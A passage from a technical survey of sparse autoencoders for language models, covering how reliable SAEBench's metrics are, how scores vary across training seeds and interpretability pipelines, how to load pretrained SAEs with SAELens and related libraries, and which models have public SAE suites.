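| TPP, 50 latents zeroed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

RAVEL's two component scores are noisy, but their average, the disentanglement score, has a standard deviation of only 0.001. If the components varied independently, that figure would be about 0.013, so they must move in opposite directions. This is probably because some runs learn a mask that copies more latents, which changes the intended attribute more often but also disturbs other attributes. The average is safer for ranking SAEs, although it doesn't show this trade-off.

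### The smallest reliable difference

The last column of the table is for a researcher who scores two SAEs once each. Suppose the SAEs are equally good and each score has a standard deviation of s. The difference between the scores then has a standard deviation of √2 × s. If s were known exactly, the difference would stay within 1.96 of these standard deviations 95% of the time. Chanin had only five runs from which to estimate s, so the multiplier has to come from the t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, which gives 2.776:

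```
smallest reliable difference = 2.776 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93 × s
```

Suppose one SAE scores 0.094 on TPP with 50 latents zeroed and another scores 0.150. The second score is 60% higher, but the gap of 0.056 is below the threshold of 3.93 × 0.021 = 0.083, so it could easily be noise. On sae-probes, a gap of 0.012 would exceed the threshold of 0.008.

Averaging several runs per SAE lowers the threshold. Under Chanin's general formula, it falls to about 2.27 × s with three runs and 1.46 × s with five. The paper gives 1.6 × s and 1.0 × s, which don't follow from the formula. With five runs per SAE, the TPP threshold would be about 0.031, so the gap of 0.056 would be reliable.

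The threshold allows a 5% chance of error for one comparison. Someone who compares seven equally good designs makes 21 pairwise comparisons and should expect about one false difference.

The thresholds also don't carry over well to other SAEs. Chanin repeated the measurement on a narrower Gemma Scope SAE and on SAEs for GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and suggests that the standard deviations differ by up to a factor of two. They differ far more for TPP, where the standard deviation with 20 latents zeroed was 0.021 on the narrower Gemma SAE and 0.001 on the GPT-2 one. A researcher relying on a small gap should measure the noise on the SAEs being compared.

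### Scores that fall during training

Chanin next trained four deliberately different SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka, with an L0 of 50 or 100. Chanin trained each SAE on 1.5 billion tokens and evaluated 28 snapshots of it during training. Reconstruction, both versions of sparse probing, automated interpretability and RAVEL disentanglement all improved with training.

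With 50 or more latents zeroed, SCR and TPP fell during training for all four SAEs, which would imply that training makes an SAE worse. With 10 zeroed, TPP rose slightly for all four, so Chanin's summary that TPP declines with training holds only when more latents are zeroed. SCR with 10 zeroed fell for the two BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens, but not for the Matryoshka ones.

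A falling score counts against a test only if training improves what the test measures, which is doubtful for SCR. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) found in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* that SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens often had less absorption than SAEs trained on 500 million. If absorption grows with training, zeroing the latents for gender would increasingly damage other concepts, and the fall in SCR would reflect a real change in the SAEs. This would also explain why the scores of Matryoshka SAEs, which resist absorption, did not decline at 10 latents. Nobody has tested this explanation, and it doesn't obviously account for the larger settings, where the Matryoshka SAEs' scores also fell.

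### Telling similar SAEs apart

A repeatable score can still be too coarse to separate two SAEs. For each metric, Chanin divided the spread between the four SAEs' average scores by the variation between snapshots of the same SAE. The ratio was 14.2 for squared error, 5.4 to 6.6 for sae-probes, 2.8 to 4.2 for the original sparse probing, 2.6 for RAVEL disentanglement and 1.8 for automated interpretability.

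These four SAEs differ more than the ones researchers usually need to choose between. For a harder test, Chanin trained four variants of Matryoshka that differ only in how many prefix widths (one to four) the training draws at random at each step. Training each variant three times with different seeds let Chanin split the variation in each metric into parts due to the variant, the training seed and the snapshot.

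If the variant made no difference, its share would exceed 20% less than once in a thousand times. Only seven of 34 metrics passed that mark:

- squared error
- explained variance
- cosine similarity
- the share of latents that are alive
- sae-probes at k = 1
- sae-probes at k = 5
- RAVEL disentanglement

The evidence is thinner than seven metrics suggests, since Zhang and Wang found that the first three rank SAEs almost identically.

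For sparse probing at k = 1, the variant accounted for 5% of the variation in scores and the training seed for 71%. For SCR with 20 latents, the figures were 15% and 68%. If each variant were trained only once, differences in these scores would mostly reflect the seed.

The metrics also ranked the four similar SAEs less consistently than the four very different ones. Among metrics with a usable signal, the average rank correlation between two metrics was 0.44 for the very different SAEs and 0.08 for the similar ones. Sparse probing at k = 1 was even negatively correlated with sparse probing at k = 10 on the similar SAEs, at −0.4, though a correlation based on four SAEs is very rough. Perhaps these SAEs are about equally good at everything except reconstruction, so there were few real differences to measure. Either way, SAEBench can't guide a choice between SAEs this similar.

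### Checking the tests against known features

The last part of the audit uses SynthSAEBench, the artificial data with 16,384 known features. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on it, using five designs at seven levels of L0, and built versions of sparse probing, TPP and SCR for the artificial features. Some probing tasks test whether one feature is active. Others test for combinations, such as feature 17 together with feature 1,098, because a human concept may not match a single feature. Automated interpretability and RAVEL need real language, so Chanin could not check them this way.

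The table shows the correlation between each test's ranking of the SAEs and their ranking by MCC, which measures how closely the SAEs' latents match the true features. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings are the same.

| Test | Smallest setting | Middle setting | Largest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features (k = 1, 4, 16) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Sparse probing, combined features (k = 1, 4, 16) | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
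| TPP (10, 100, 500 latents zeroed) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| SCR (10, 100, 500 latents zeroed) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing tracks true quality reasonably well, but its scores can get too close to the maximum to separate SAEs. At k = 16, nearly every SAE detected single features with over 99% accuracy, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

TPP with 10 latents, which Chanin treats as the standard setting, was unrelated to MCC. But it had a correlation of 0.42 with MCC when the test used rare features that the SAEs had no room to represent. A good test should show no correlation there, so TPP seems to be affected by something other than how clean the latents are.

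SCR with 10 latents correlated fairly well with MCC, but it scored a perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Chanin built the perfect SAE by using the 4,096 most common true features as its latents. The fixed number of latents may be the cause. If one latent holds the whole unwanted concept, zeroing ten removes nine others that the classifier might need, whereas a worse SAE that spreads the concept over ten latents loses nothing useful. This would also explain why the correlation turns negative when more latents are zeroed, since each unnecessary deletion does more harm in a cleaner SAE.

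Chanin also reports that SCR's correlation with MCC went from 0.90 to −0.10 when properties of the artificial data changed, such as how often features fire. Each figure comes from only five trained SAEs, few enough that a rank correlation can shift that much by chance.

### What this does to earlier results

Chanin recommends that researchers avoid both SCR and TPP. The case against TPP is strong, because its score is mostly noise and unrelated to quality at small settings, and declines with training at large ones. The case against SCR is weaker with 20 or fewer latents, where its score correlated positively with true quality on the main artificial dataset.

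Matryoshka's lead in SAEBench came from its wins on absorption, sparse probing, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. Without TPP and SCR, three wins remain, and the one on sparse probing was narrow enough to be noise. The nearly tenfold gap in absorption that Bussmann and colleagues measured is much too large to be noise, although the audit did not cover absorption. Matryoshka's lead on SCR is probably not reseed noise either. The Gemma Scope SAE scored 0.26 with 20 latents zeroed, so a 30% advantage would be about 0.08, more than twice the smallest reliable difference of 0.031. The evidence still favors Matryoshka, but less strongly than before.

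The findings about width lose more support. Karvonen and colleagues attributed the lower SCR scores of wider SAEs to feature splitting, partly because the gap persisted with up to 500 latents zeroed. But on the artificial data, worse SAEs tended to get higher SCR scores when 100 or 500 latents were zeroed. So the results at those settings can't rule out the simpler explanation that zeroing a fixed number of latents changes less of a wider SAE. The evidence that wide SAEs isolate concepts less well now comes mainly from the absorption score.

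If TPP is a poor measure, two puzzling results also need no deep explanation. Denser SAEs did better on TPP but not on SCR, which Karvonen and colleagues could not fully explain, and SAEs for a randomly initialised Pythia-1B beat those for the trained model on TPP.

The audit also has limits. Its training experiments all used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The four very different SAEs had one training seed each, and the similar ones had three, the minimum for separating the sources of variation. Chanin co-authored SAEBench, so bias against that suite is less likely. But Chanin also helped create SynthSAEBench, so the artificial data that the audit uses as ground truth reflects Chanin's own assumptions about what features are like, and it may not be realistic. Chanin found sae-probes the most reliable test overall, but the check against known features used a simpler form of sparse probing.

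### Pipeline choices in automated interpretability

The reseed noise for automated interpretability was small, but Chanin kept the text source, the models and the instructions fixed. Two research groups rarely use the same ones. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how much such choices matter. They used SAEs for Pythia-160M and for Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model, and scored roughly 250 latents per experiment while changing one thing at a time:

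- the text collection (web text from two sources, Wikipedia or computer code)
- the random draw of 10 examples from a latent's 100 strongest
- the model that writes the description (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini)
- the wording of the description (the original or one of three paraphrases)
- the SAE design (BatchTopK, Matryoshka or ReLU)

The four scores were simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. Purity measures whether a latent's strongest activations are limited to the concept in its description. The table gives the percentage of the variation due to each choice, with Pythia first and Apertus second. These percentages exclude variation from real differences between latents.

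| Score | Text collection | Draw | Describing model | Wording | SAE design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 38 / 39 | 50 / 47 | 5 / 5 | 4 / 5 | 2 / 3 |
| Detection | 60 / 46 | 20 / 17 | 11 / 9 | 8 / 13 | 1 / 15 |
| Fuzzing | 48 / 29 | 11 / 8 | 11 / 6 | 29 / 57 | 0 / 0 |
| Purity | 24 / 23 | 63 / 62 | 7 / 9 | 7 / 5 | 0 / 1 |

The simulation score for one latent in the Pythia SAE ranged from −0.18 to 0.73 across the five draws, even though all five led to nearly the same description, about algebraic equations and variables. The detection score was 0.65 every time. Checking that descriptions agree therefore can't replace repeating the scoring.

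The rankings of latents were unstable too. On Apertus, the ten latents with the best detection scores in one draw overlapped with the top ten in another draw no more than they would by chance. This matters to anyone who uses the scores to pick latents for steering or closer study.

The small share for SAE design in this table doesn't rule out a measurable effect. The table mostly uses scores of individual latents, whereas SAEBench averages the scores of over 1,000. Averaging reduces the noise from individual latents but not a real difference between designs, so even a tiny effect here could be detectable in the averages. The designs may also just be similar on this measure, since SAEBench found no clear leader among them.

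Averaging does not remove every problem. On Pythia, the mean simulation score over all latents ranged from −0.12 to 0.52 across the five draws. Independent random errors should nearly cancel out over more than 200 latents. The five means were also in the same order on Apertus, with similar values, so something common to all the latents in a draw must have shifted the means. Mean detection scores on Pythia stayed between 0.61 and 0.63, which is reassuring for SAEBench, whose test is a form of detection, but less so for studies that use simulation.

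van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the evaluation with several draws before comparing designs, and reporting the text collection, the sampling method, the number of draws, the describing model and at least one measure of stability. They kept the judge model fixed, so their figures leave out another possible source of variation.

### Retraining with another seed

Even a perfectly repeatable evaluation describes only one trained SAE. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They matched the latents of the two SAEs one to one to maximize total similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least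 0.7 each time.

Two SAEs with 131,000 latents for an MLP in Llama 3 8B shared only about 30% of their latents. Two with 32,000 latents for Pythia-160M shared 42%. Across nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no match in any of the other eight. The overlap fell with greater width and higher L0, and rose with longer training.

Some of the unshared latents are interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 on detection, but its similarity to its partner in the other SAE was only 0.10. A single SAE therefore misses many concepts that another run would find. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives one useful way of dividing up the activations, not a complete list of the features a model uses.

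In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the others contained a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of the other SAEs. Most latents reappeared in nearly every SAE, a smaller group in almost none, and few fell in between.

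The unstable latents fired less than half as often as the stable ones, and many responded to word fragments or punctuation. Removing them did little harm to reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many to offset their lower frequency. An overlap of 30% can therefore overstate how much two SAEs differ in practice.

Unstable latents from different runs also occupied similar regions of activation space, which suggests that the SAEs divide the same region in different ways. But some overlap between runs is unsurprising because the region is large. The researchers measured its effective dimension at about 60% of the whole space, compared with 80% for the stable latents.

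### Consistency as a score

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers should report consistency between training runs alongside the usual metrics. Their score, PW-MCC, is calculated like MCC but compares two trained SAEs with each other, so it needs no known features.

A TopK SAE for Pythia-160M with about 16,000 latents had an average score of 0.80, with averages of 0.51 for the rarest latents and 0.96 for the most frequent. Paired latents with similar directions usually represented similar concepts. A language model rated the similarity of their descriptions from 1 to 10. Pairs with a direction similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and less similar pairs averaged 4.1 or lower.

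A PW-MCC of 0.80 doesn't contradict an overlap of 42%, because PW-MCC is an average similarity and overlap is the share of latents that pass a strict test. The SAEs also differed in width and site. However, Song and colleagues found TopK SAEs more consistent than standard ReLU SAEs, while Paulo and Belrose found the reverse on GPT-2. Song's group chose the settings that made each design most consistent, and many of their ReLU latents rarely fired, which lowered the average. Neither result shows which design is more consistent in general.

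Consistency is also an imperfect guide to correctness. In one of Song's artificial tests, SAEs with 160 latents for 80 true features matched those features well, with an MCC of 0.95. Their MCC with each other was only 0.77, because different runs used the spare latents differently. Two runs could also agree closely because both have learned the same flawed latents, since absorption lowers the training loss.

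Two SAEs can score almost the same on SAEBench and have mostly different latents, so the other scores can't replace a measure of consistency. Ghosh and colleagues compared BatchTopK SAEs for Gemma-2-2B trained on fewer tokens with one trained on 500 million. Only 2% of latents had a strict match in the fully trained SAE after 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million, yet reconstruction and sparse probing scores were already close to those of the fully trained SAE.

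Measuring consistency takes at least one extra training run, and people who download an SAE usually can't do it with the release alone. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed, so no two of them differ only in seed. The shared seed may also have inflated the similarity that other researchers found between Gemma Scope SAEs at neighbouring layers.

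## Software libraries that supply pretrained sparse autoencoders

Most people who work with SAEs download one that somebody else trained. SAELens is the main library for this, and its developers expect more users to load pretrained SAEs than to train their own. Loading one takes a few lines of code, but the code usually runs without an error message even when the SAE and the activations don't match.

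### SAELens

SAELens is an open-source Python library by Joseph Bloom, Curt Tigges, Anthony Duong and David Chanin. It belongs to Decode Research, the organisation behind the website Neuronpedia. *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) names Chanin as its active developer. The current documentation covers version 6, which was first released as 6.0.0 on 14 July 2025, according to piwheels' *sae-lens*.

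A user loads an SAE by calling `SAE.from_pretrained` with the name of a release, which is a group of SAEs published together, and the identifier of one SAE in that group. SAELens looks up the release in its registry, a file that links each name to weights on Hugging Face, and downloads the weights. The loaded SAE's `encode` method turns activations into latents, and its `decode` method turns latents back into activations.

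Before version 6, the same call returned the SAE, its settings and a record of how often each latent fires. It now returns only the SAE. Code in the old form should still run, with a warning. Hugging Face still shows the old form on pages such as Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, with placeholders for the two names.

### From an identifier to a list of latents

A researcher who wants to know which latents are active when Gemma-2-2B reads the last token of "The capital of France is" can use an SAE from the release `gemma-scope-2b-pt-res-canonical`. Google's *gemma-scope-2b-pt-res* explains that "2b-pt" refers to the base version of the two-billion-parameter model and "res" to the residual stream. The identifier `layer_12/width_16k/canonical` selects the SAE for layer 12 with a width of about 16,000.

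```python
import torch
from sae_lens import SAE
from transformers import AutoModelForCausalLM, AutoTokenizer

name = "google/gemma-2-2b"
tok = AutoTokenizer.from_pretrained(name)
lm = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(name)
sae = SAE.from_pretrained("gemma-scope-2b-pt-res-canonical",
                          "layer_12/width_16k/canonical")

kept = {}
def keep(module, args, out):
    kept["x"] = out[0] if isinstance(out, tuple) else out

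hook = lm.model.layers[12].register_forward_hook(keep)
with torch.no_grad():
    lm(**tok("The capital of France is", return_tensors="pt"))
    h = sae.encode(kept["x"])[0, -1]
hook.remove()

for i in h.nonzero().flatten().tolist():
    print(i, h[i].item())
```

The code does the following:

1. It loads the language model, its tokenizer and the SAE. The SAE's encoder and decoder each have 2,304 × 16,384 weights, which makes a download of about 300 MB.
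2. It attaches a hook to layer 12. A hook is a small function that runs whenever the layer does, and this one keeps a copy of the layer's output.
3. It runs the model on the prompt. The copy now holds one vector of 2,304 numbers for each token.
4. It encodes those vectors and keeps the 16,384 latent values for the last token.
5. It prints the index and value of every latent that is not zero.

The output is only a list of numbers, so the researcher looks up a latent's index on Neuronpedia to find out what that latent responds to. A similar example in SAELens' *Usage Guide* prints only the ten strongest latents. This SAE has an average L0 of about 80, so the top ten are typically an eighth of the full list.

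Hooks are enough for reading latents, but SAELens provides the `HookedSAETransformer` class for changing them. This class inserts the SAE into the model's computation, so a user can set a latent to zero and see how the predictions change. It builds on TransformerLens, a library that gives every site in a model a standard name. Some newer models, including Gemma 3, need a different class that is still in beta. The SAE also works with NNsight, a library for reading and editing a model's activations.

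Researchers running SCR and TPP add back the reconstruction error after an edit, but SAELens does so only if the user turns on `use_error_term`. Without the error term, reconstruction by this SAE raises the model's loss from 2.94 to 3.05 even with no latents edited. The guide's NNsight example of zeroing latents leaves the error out, so its results are best compared with a first run in which no latents are zeroed.

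### In the registry or only on Hugging Face

SAELens can't load every SAE uploaded to Hugging Face. If an SAE is in the SAELens registry, the user needs only two short names, the release and the identifier. If it is in SAELens's own file format but not in the registry, the user gives the name of the Hugging Face repository as the release and the path to the SAE within it as the identifier. *OLMo-3-7B-Think Sparse Autoencoders*, by dams2005, offers SAEs packaged this way, with one folder for each. The SAELens developers ask people to tag such repositories "saelens", which makes them searchable.

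SAEs in other formats need a custom loader, a function that reads another library's files and returns settings and weights in the form that SAELens uses. Besides matching the names of the matrices, the loader must reproduce the activation function and any thresholds or scaling that the original code applied, or the SAE will load but give wrong values. The SAELens developers invite people to contribute good loaders.

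Some SAEs are hard to find. The Hugging Face page *sae_qwen3_8b_L24_d65k_k80* describes a BatchTopK SAE from July 2026 for layer 24 of Qwen3-8B. Users load it with a class from the dictionary_learning library. The page has no metadata, so a search by tag would miss it. It also wrongly credits EleutherAI with developing dictionary_learning.

### dictionary_learning and sparsify

Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEBench's SAEs with *dictionary_learning*, a library by Marks, Karvonen and Mueller. It is mainly for training. It has a separate training procedure for each of several SAE designs, which makes it convenient for comparing them, and it reads activations through NNsight. Its `from_pretrained` method loads weights from a file path, so the user normally has to find and download the file first. It can also import SAEs from SAELens, but only JumpReLU ones.

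SAEBench's own SAEs, which researchers can use as baselines, are in six Hugging Face repositories, one for each combination of model and width. The benchmark accepts SAEs from either library. According to its PyPI page, it can run on any object with `encode` and `decode` methods and a few settings, so researchers can score an unusual SAE without converting it first.

EleutherAI maintains a third library, sparsify, which trains TopK SAEs and transcoders. PyPI's *Sparsify transformers with SAEs and transcoders* documents version 1.3.0. Sparsify differs from most alternatives mainly in that it computes activations during training instead of storing them on disk. At two bytes per number, storing the activations from one layer of Gemma-2-2B would take about 4.6 kB per token, or 2.3 TB for SAEBench's 500 million training tokens. However, a researcher who trains a second SAE with different settings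 has to run the language model over all the text again.

Loading works much as it does in SAELens. `Sae.load_from_hub` loads one SAE, given a repository name and a site such as `layers.10`, and `Sae.load_many` loads the SAEs for all layers at once.

### Neuronpedia

Neuronpedia is a website for browsing SAEs without writing code. Each latent has a page showing texts that activate it and usually a machine-written description, and visitors can amplify latents in some models to see the effect. The site's code has been open source since March 2025. Neuronpedia now covers much more than SAEs, and in November 2026 it added 8.6 million neurons from nine models, according to its publication *The Residual Stream*.

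Neuronpedia's *Sparse Autoencoder* gives the site's naming scheme as MODEL@LAYER-DESCRIPTION-AUTHOR. For example, GPT2-SMALL@9-RES-JB is Joseph Bloom's SAE for the residual stream at layer 9 of GPT-2 Small. SAEs for the same activation site at different layers form a set, and one or more sets form a release. Newer names follow the scheme less closely, and the Gemma Scope SAE in the code above appears as `12-gemmascope-res-16k`, with the width in place of the author's initials.

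Johnny Lin of Decode Research built Neuronpedia's browser for SAEBench results, which lets users plot scores for more than 200 SAEs. Neuronpedia also has results pages for individual SAEs. The page *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* lists scores of 0.83 for automated interpretability and 0.76 for sparse probing with one latent. It also lists the two parts of the TPP score separately. When 20 latents are set to zero, accuracy falls by 0.07 for the intended probes and by 0.01 for the others.

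### What can go wrong

The most likely mistake is to read activations from the wrong place. Every layer's residual stream in Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 numbers per token, and so do the outputs of its MLPs, so the matrix sizes match whichever one the user picks. The naming conventions make this easy to do:

| Tool | Name for the residual stream after layer 12 |
|---|---|
| Gemma Scope releases in SAELens | `layer_12/...` |
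| TransformerLens | `blocks.12.hook_resid_post` |
| Hugging Face Transformers | output of `layers[12]` |
| sparsify | `layers.12` |
| Neuronpedia | `12-gemmascope-res-16k` |

Identifiers also differ between releases within SAELens. *A Bunch of Matryoshka SAEs* uses TransformerLens names such as `blocks.5.hook_resid_post`, while an older GPT-2 release has `blocks.8.hook_resid_pre`. "Pre" means the residual stream before layer 8, which is the same as the stream after layer 7. When Hugging Face Transformers returns all the hidden states, the list starts with the token embeddings, so the output of layer 12 is at position 13. The example code for sparsify pairs SAEs with this list in order, which is correct if the release includes an SAE for the embeddings. If the release's SAEs start at layer 0, each one receives activations from one layer too early.

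A subtler problem is that some saved weights work only on rescaled activations. Developers often rescale activations to a standard size before training so that the same training settings work across layers. When dictionary_learning does this, it adjusts the weights before saving them, so users can feed in raw activations. Suppose instead that a developer divided activations by 149, their average length at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, during training and saved the weights without adjusting them. A latent with a threshold of 0.05 and an encoder output of 0.02 should stay off, but on raw activations its encoder output would be about 3, so it would fire, as would many other latents.

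By default, TransformerLens processes a model's weights when loading them, for instance by centring those that write to the residual stream. This processing is meant to leave the model's predictions unchanged, but it can change the activations. Most SAEs were trained on activations from unprocessed models, so the SAELens guide recommends loading the model with `from_pretrained_no_processing`.

Google's release names differ only in "pt" for the base model and "it" for the instruct one, so it is also easy to load an SAE for the wrong variant. Sometimes the mismatch is deliberate. According to Neuronpedia's settings for SAEBench's unlearning test, the test ran the base-model SAE on the instruct version of Gemma-2-2B, and the SAE scored only 0.08.

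Special tokens can inflate L0 if the SAE's developers left them out of training. Suppose an SAE activates 80 latents on each ordinary token and 5,000 on the beginning-of-sequence token. The average L0 is (127 × 80 + 5,000) / 128, or about 118, in a 128-token passage and 900 in a six-token prompt. The SAELens guide skips the first token when calculating L0 in one example but not in another.

The word "canonical" causes a different kind of error, because the SAE loads correctly but may be a poor choice. Google trained several SAEs of different sparsity for each layer and width, and "canonical" means the one with an average L0 closest to 100. Google expects this default to be reasonably useful for most tasks, but nobody selected it for its scores. For the newer suite, *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* suggests an L0 of 30 to 60 for finding latents tied to a model's behaviour.

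The "canonical" label is also not part of the published weights. Google deleted the folders with that name from its repository, so only the registry determines which SAE the label refers to. The remaining folder names include the L0, as in `layer_20/width_16k/average_l0_71`. A paper is easier to reproduce if it uses one of these names instead of "canonical", though Google warns that there are small labelling errors and that some SAEs appear twice.

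### A quick check

A user can catch most of these mistakes by measuring L0 and explained variance again and comparing them with published figures. The guide's first example calculates L0 on random numbers, which shows that the code runs but not that the SAE fits the model. A real check needs real text:

1. Print `sae.cfg.metadata.model_name` and `sae.cfg.metadata.hook_name`, and compare them with the model and site in use.
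2. Take a few hundred passages from the text collection behind the published figures, cut to the same length.
3. Collect the activations and remove the special tokens if the published figures exclude them.
4. Run the code below, where `x` has one row for each remaining token.

```python
with torch.no_grad():
    h = sae.encode(x)
    error = (x - sae.decode(h)).pow(2).sum()
    total = (x - x.mean(0)).pow(2).sum()

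print("L0:", (h > 0).sum(-1).float().mean().item())
print("explained variance:", (1 - error / total).item())
```

For the Gemma Scope SAE above, Neuronpedia lists an L0 of 80.47 and an explained variance of 0.75, measured on text from the Pile, a public collection. A new measurement is unlikely to match these values exactly. Delisle and Tan measured an explained variance of 0.794 on Wikipedia for a Gemma Scope SAE with the same layer and width and nearly the same L0, so a difference of about 0.04 can come from the choice of text and tokens. An L0 of 600 or an explained variance of 0.2 would indicate an error.

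Squared error is a worse figure to compare because projects define it differently. Neuronpedia's value of 1.54 is the average over the 2,304 coordinates of each activation, while the dictionary_learning documentation uses the sum, which would be about 3,550 for the same SAE. Published figures can also be wrong. *Some open source dictionaries and dictionary learning*, which announced the first dictionary_learning SAEs, originally reported squared errors that were much too high but has since been corrected.

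The check has two limitations. For a TopK SAE, only the explained variance is informative, because the SAE activates K latents on almost any input, including noise. And if an instruct model's activations are close to those of its base model, both figures may look normal even when the wrong model is loaded. Only comparing the names in step 1 is sure to reveal that error.

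## Which models have public sparse autoencoders

In late 2026, researchers can download SAEs for dozens of language models, most of them from Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen families. Some models with up to about 35 billion parameters have an SAE for every layer. Only a few SAEs exist for larger models, each for a single layer, and the strongest open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) seem to have none.

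### The main suites

The early public SAEs were for small models. *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* provided one for each of the 12 layers of GPT-2 Small, which has about 124 million parameters. Their L0 ranges from 12 at the first layer to 71 at layer 9. Inserting the SAE for the last layer raises the model's loss from 3.3 to 3.57. OpenAI released SAEs with about 32,000 and 128,000 latents for several sites in the same model, and Neuronpedia keeps copies on Hugging Face. Pythia-70M also has public SAEs, and SAEBench's baselines cover one layer of Pythia-160M.

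Later suites cover larger models and usually every layer. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) describes Google DeepMind's suite for Gemma 2, and *Llama Scope* (He, Shu et al., 2024) describes one for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2025) covers Gemma 3, and *Qwen-Scope* covers seven Qwen models. Another group at Alibaba trained SAEs for the instruct versions of Qwen3, described in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang et al., 2026).

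| Suite | Model and variant | Layers | Sites | Widths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope (July 2024) | Gemma-2-2B base | All 26 | Residual, attention, MLP, transcoders | 16K, 65K; up to 1M at some layers |
| | Gemma-2-9B base | All 42 | Residual, attention, MLP | 16K, 131K; up to 1M at some layers |
| | Gemma-2-27B base | 3 of 46 | Residual | 131K |
| | Gemma-2-9B instruct | 3 of 42 | Residual | 16K, 131K |
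| Llama Scope (October 2024) | Llama-3.1-8B base | All 32 | Residual, attention, MLP, transcoders | 32K, 128K |
| Gemma Scope 2 (December 2025) | Gemma 3 at 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B, base and instruct | All | Residual, attention, MLP, transcoders | 16K to 256K; up to 1M at four layers |
| Qwen-Scope (May 2026) | Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3.5-2B base | All | Residual | 32K |
| | Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B base | All | Residual | 64K |
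| | Qwen3.5-27B instruct | All 64 | Residual | 80K |
| | Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B base | All | Residual | 32K, 128K |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE (June 2026) | Qwen3-1.7B instruct | All 28 | Residual, attention, MLP | 16K, 65K |
| | Qwen3-4B instruct | All | Residual, attention, MLP | 16K |
| | Qwen3-8B instruct | First 9 | Residual | 65K |

The suites also differ in design, sparsity and training text:

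| Suite | Design | L0 | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | JumpReLU | Several levels | Google's own |
| Llama Scope | TopK, converted to JumpReLU | About 50 | SlimPajama (public) |
| Gemma Scope 2 | JumpReLU with a Matryoshka loss | Several levels | Google's own |
| Qwen-Scope | TopK | 50 or 100 | Alibaba's own |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | JumpReLU | 80 or 160 | FineWeb-Edu (public) |

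The Qwen3-Instruct SAEs may not be available yet. Their paper describes them as a public release, but according to a footnote, the code and weights will be released "in the coming months", and Neuronpedia's list from October 2026 does not include them. The paper's comparison of suites wrongly lists Qwen3-Instruct SAE as covering every layer, although it covers only layers 0 to 8 of Qwen3-8B, and omits Qwen-Scope's widest SAEs.

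Gemma Scope 2 is the most complete suite. At four depths in each model, it offers more widths and sparsity levels than at other layers, so researchers can study how those choices affect the latents. According to Google, it also has two kinds of dictionary that span layers. A crosscoder uses one set of latents to reconstruct activations from several layers, in this case the same four. Each latent in a cross-layer transcoder reads from one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs of that layer and later ones. The suite includes cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest model sizes, 270M and 1B.

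The suites' headline numbers are not comparable because they are counts of different things. Llama Scope's "256 SAEs" include 64 transcoders. Qwen-Scope's "14 groups" each contain one SAE per layer, for a total of 544 SAEs. Lieberum and colleagues count more than 400 SAEs in Gemma Scope, or over 2,000 if every sparsity level is counted separately.

A release with many SAEs may still have few for some of its models. Gemma Scope has 431 SAEs, excluding transcoders and counting each combination of model, layer, site and width once. Of these, 422 are for the 2B and 9B base models, six are for the 9B instruct model and three are for the 27B model.

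### How many models have SAEs

On 14 October 2026, Neuronpedia (2026) listed 40 models. It lists base and instruct versions separately, so the five sizes of Gemma 3 account for ten entries.

| Family | Models listed |
|---|---|
| Gemma | 18 (five Gemma 2, ten Gemma 3, three Gemma 4) |
| Qwen | 12 |
| Llama | 3 |
| OpenAI | 3 (GPT-2 Small, gpt-oss-20b and CircuitGPT-Python) |
| Olmo | 2 |
| Pythia | 1 |
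| DeepSeek | 1 |

Gemma and Qwen models make up 30 of the 40 with public sparse autoencoders (SAEs), partly because Google and Alibaba funded and released large suites of SAEs for their own models. The SAEs for the three Llama models come from groups outside Meta, including Fudan University, EleutherAI and Goodfire.

Neuronpedia's model list is only a rough guide to which models have SAEs, because the site also hosts other interpretability tools. The list includes DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.6-27B, for example, but neither is listed in any of the site's SAE releases. It also omits SAEs available only on Hugging Face, such as those from *REINS SAE*. These are BatchTopK SAEs for every layer of the base versions of Qwen3.5-2B and Qwen3.5-4B, theLatter of which Qwen-Scope does not cover.

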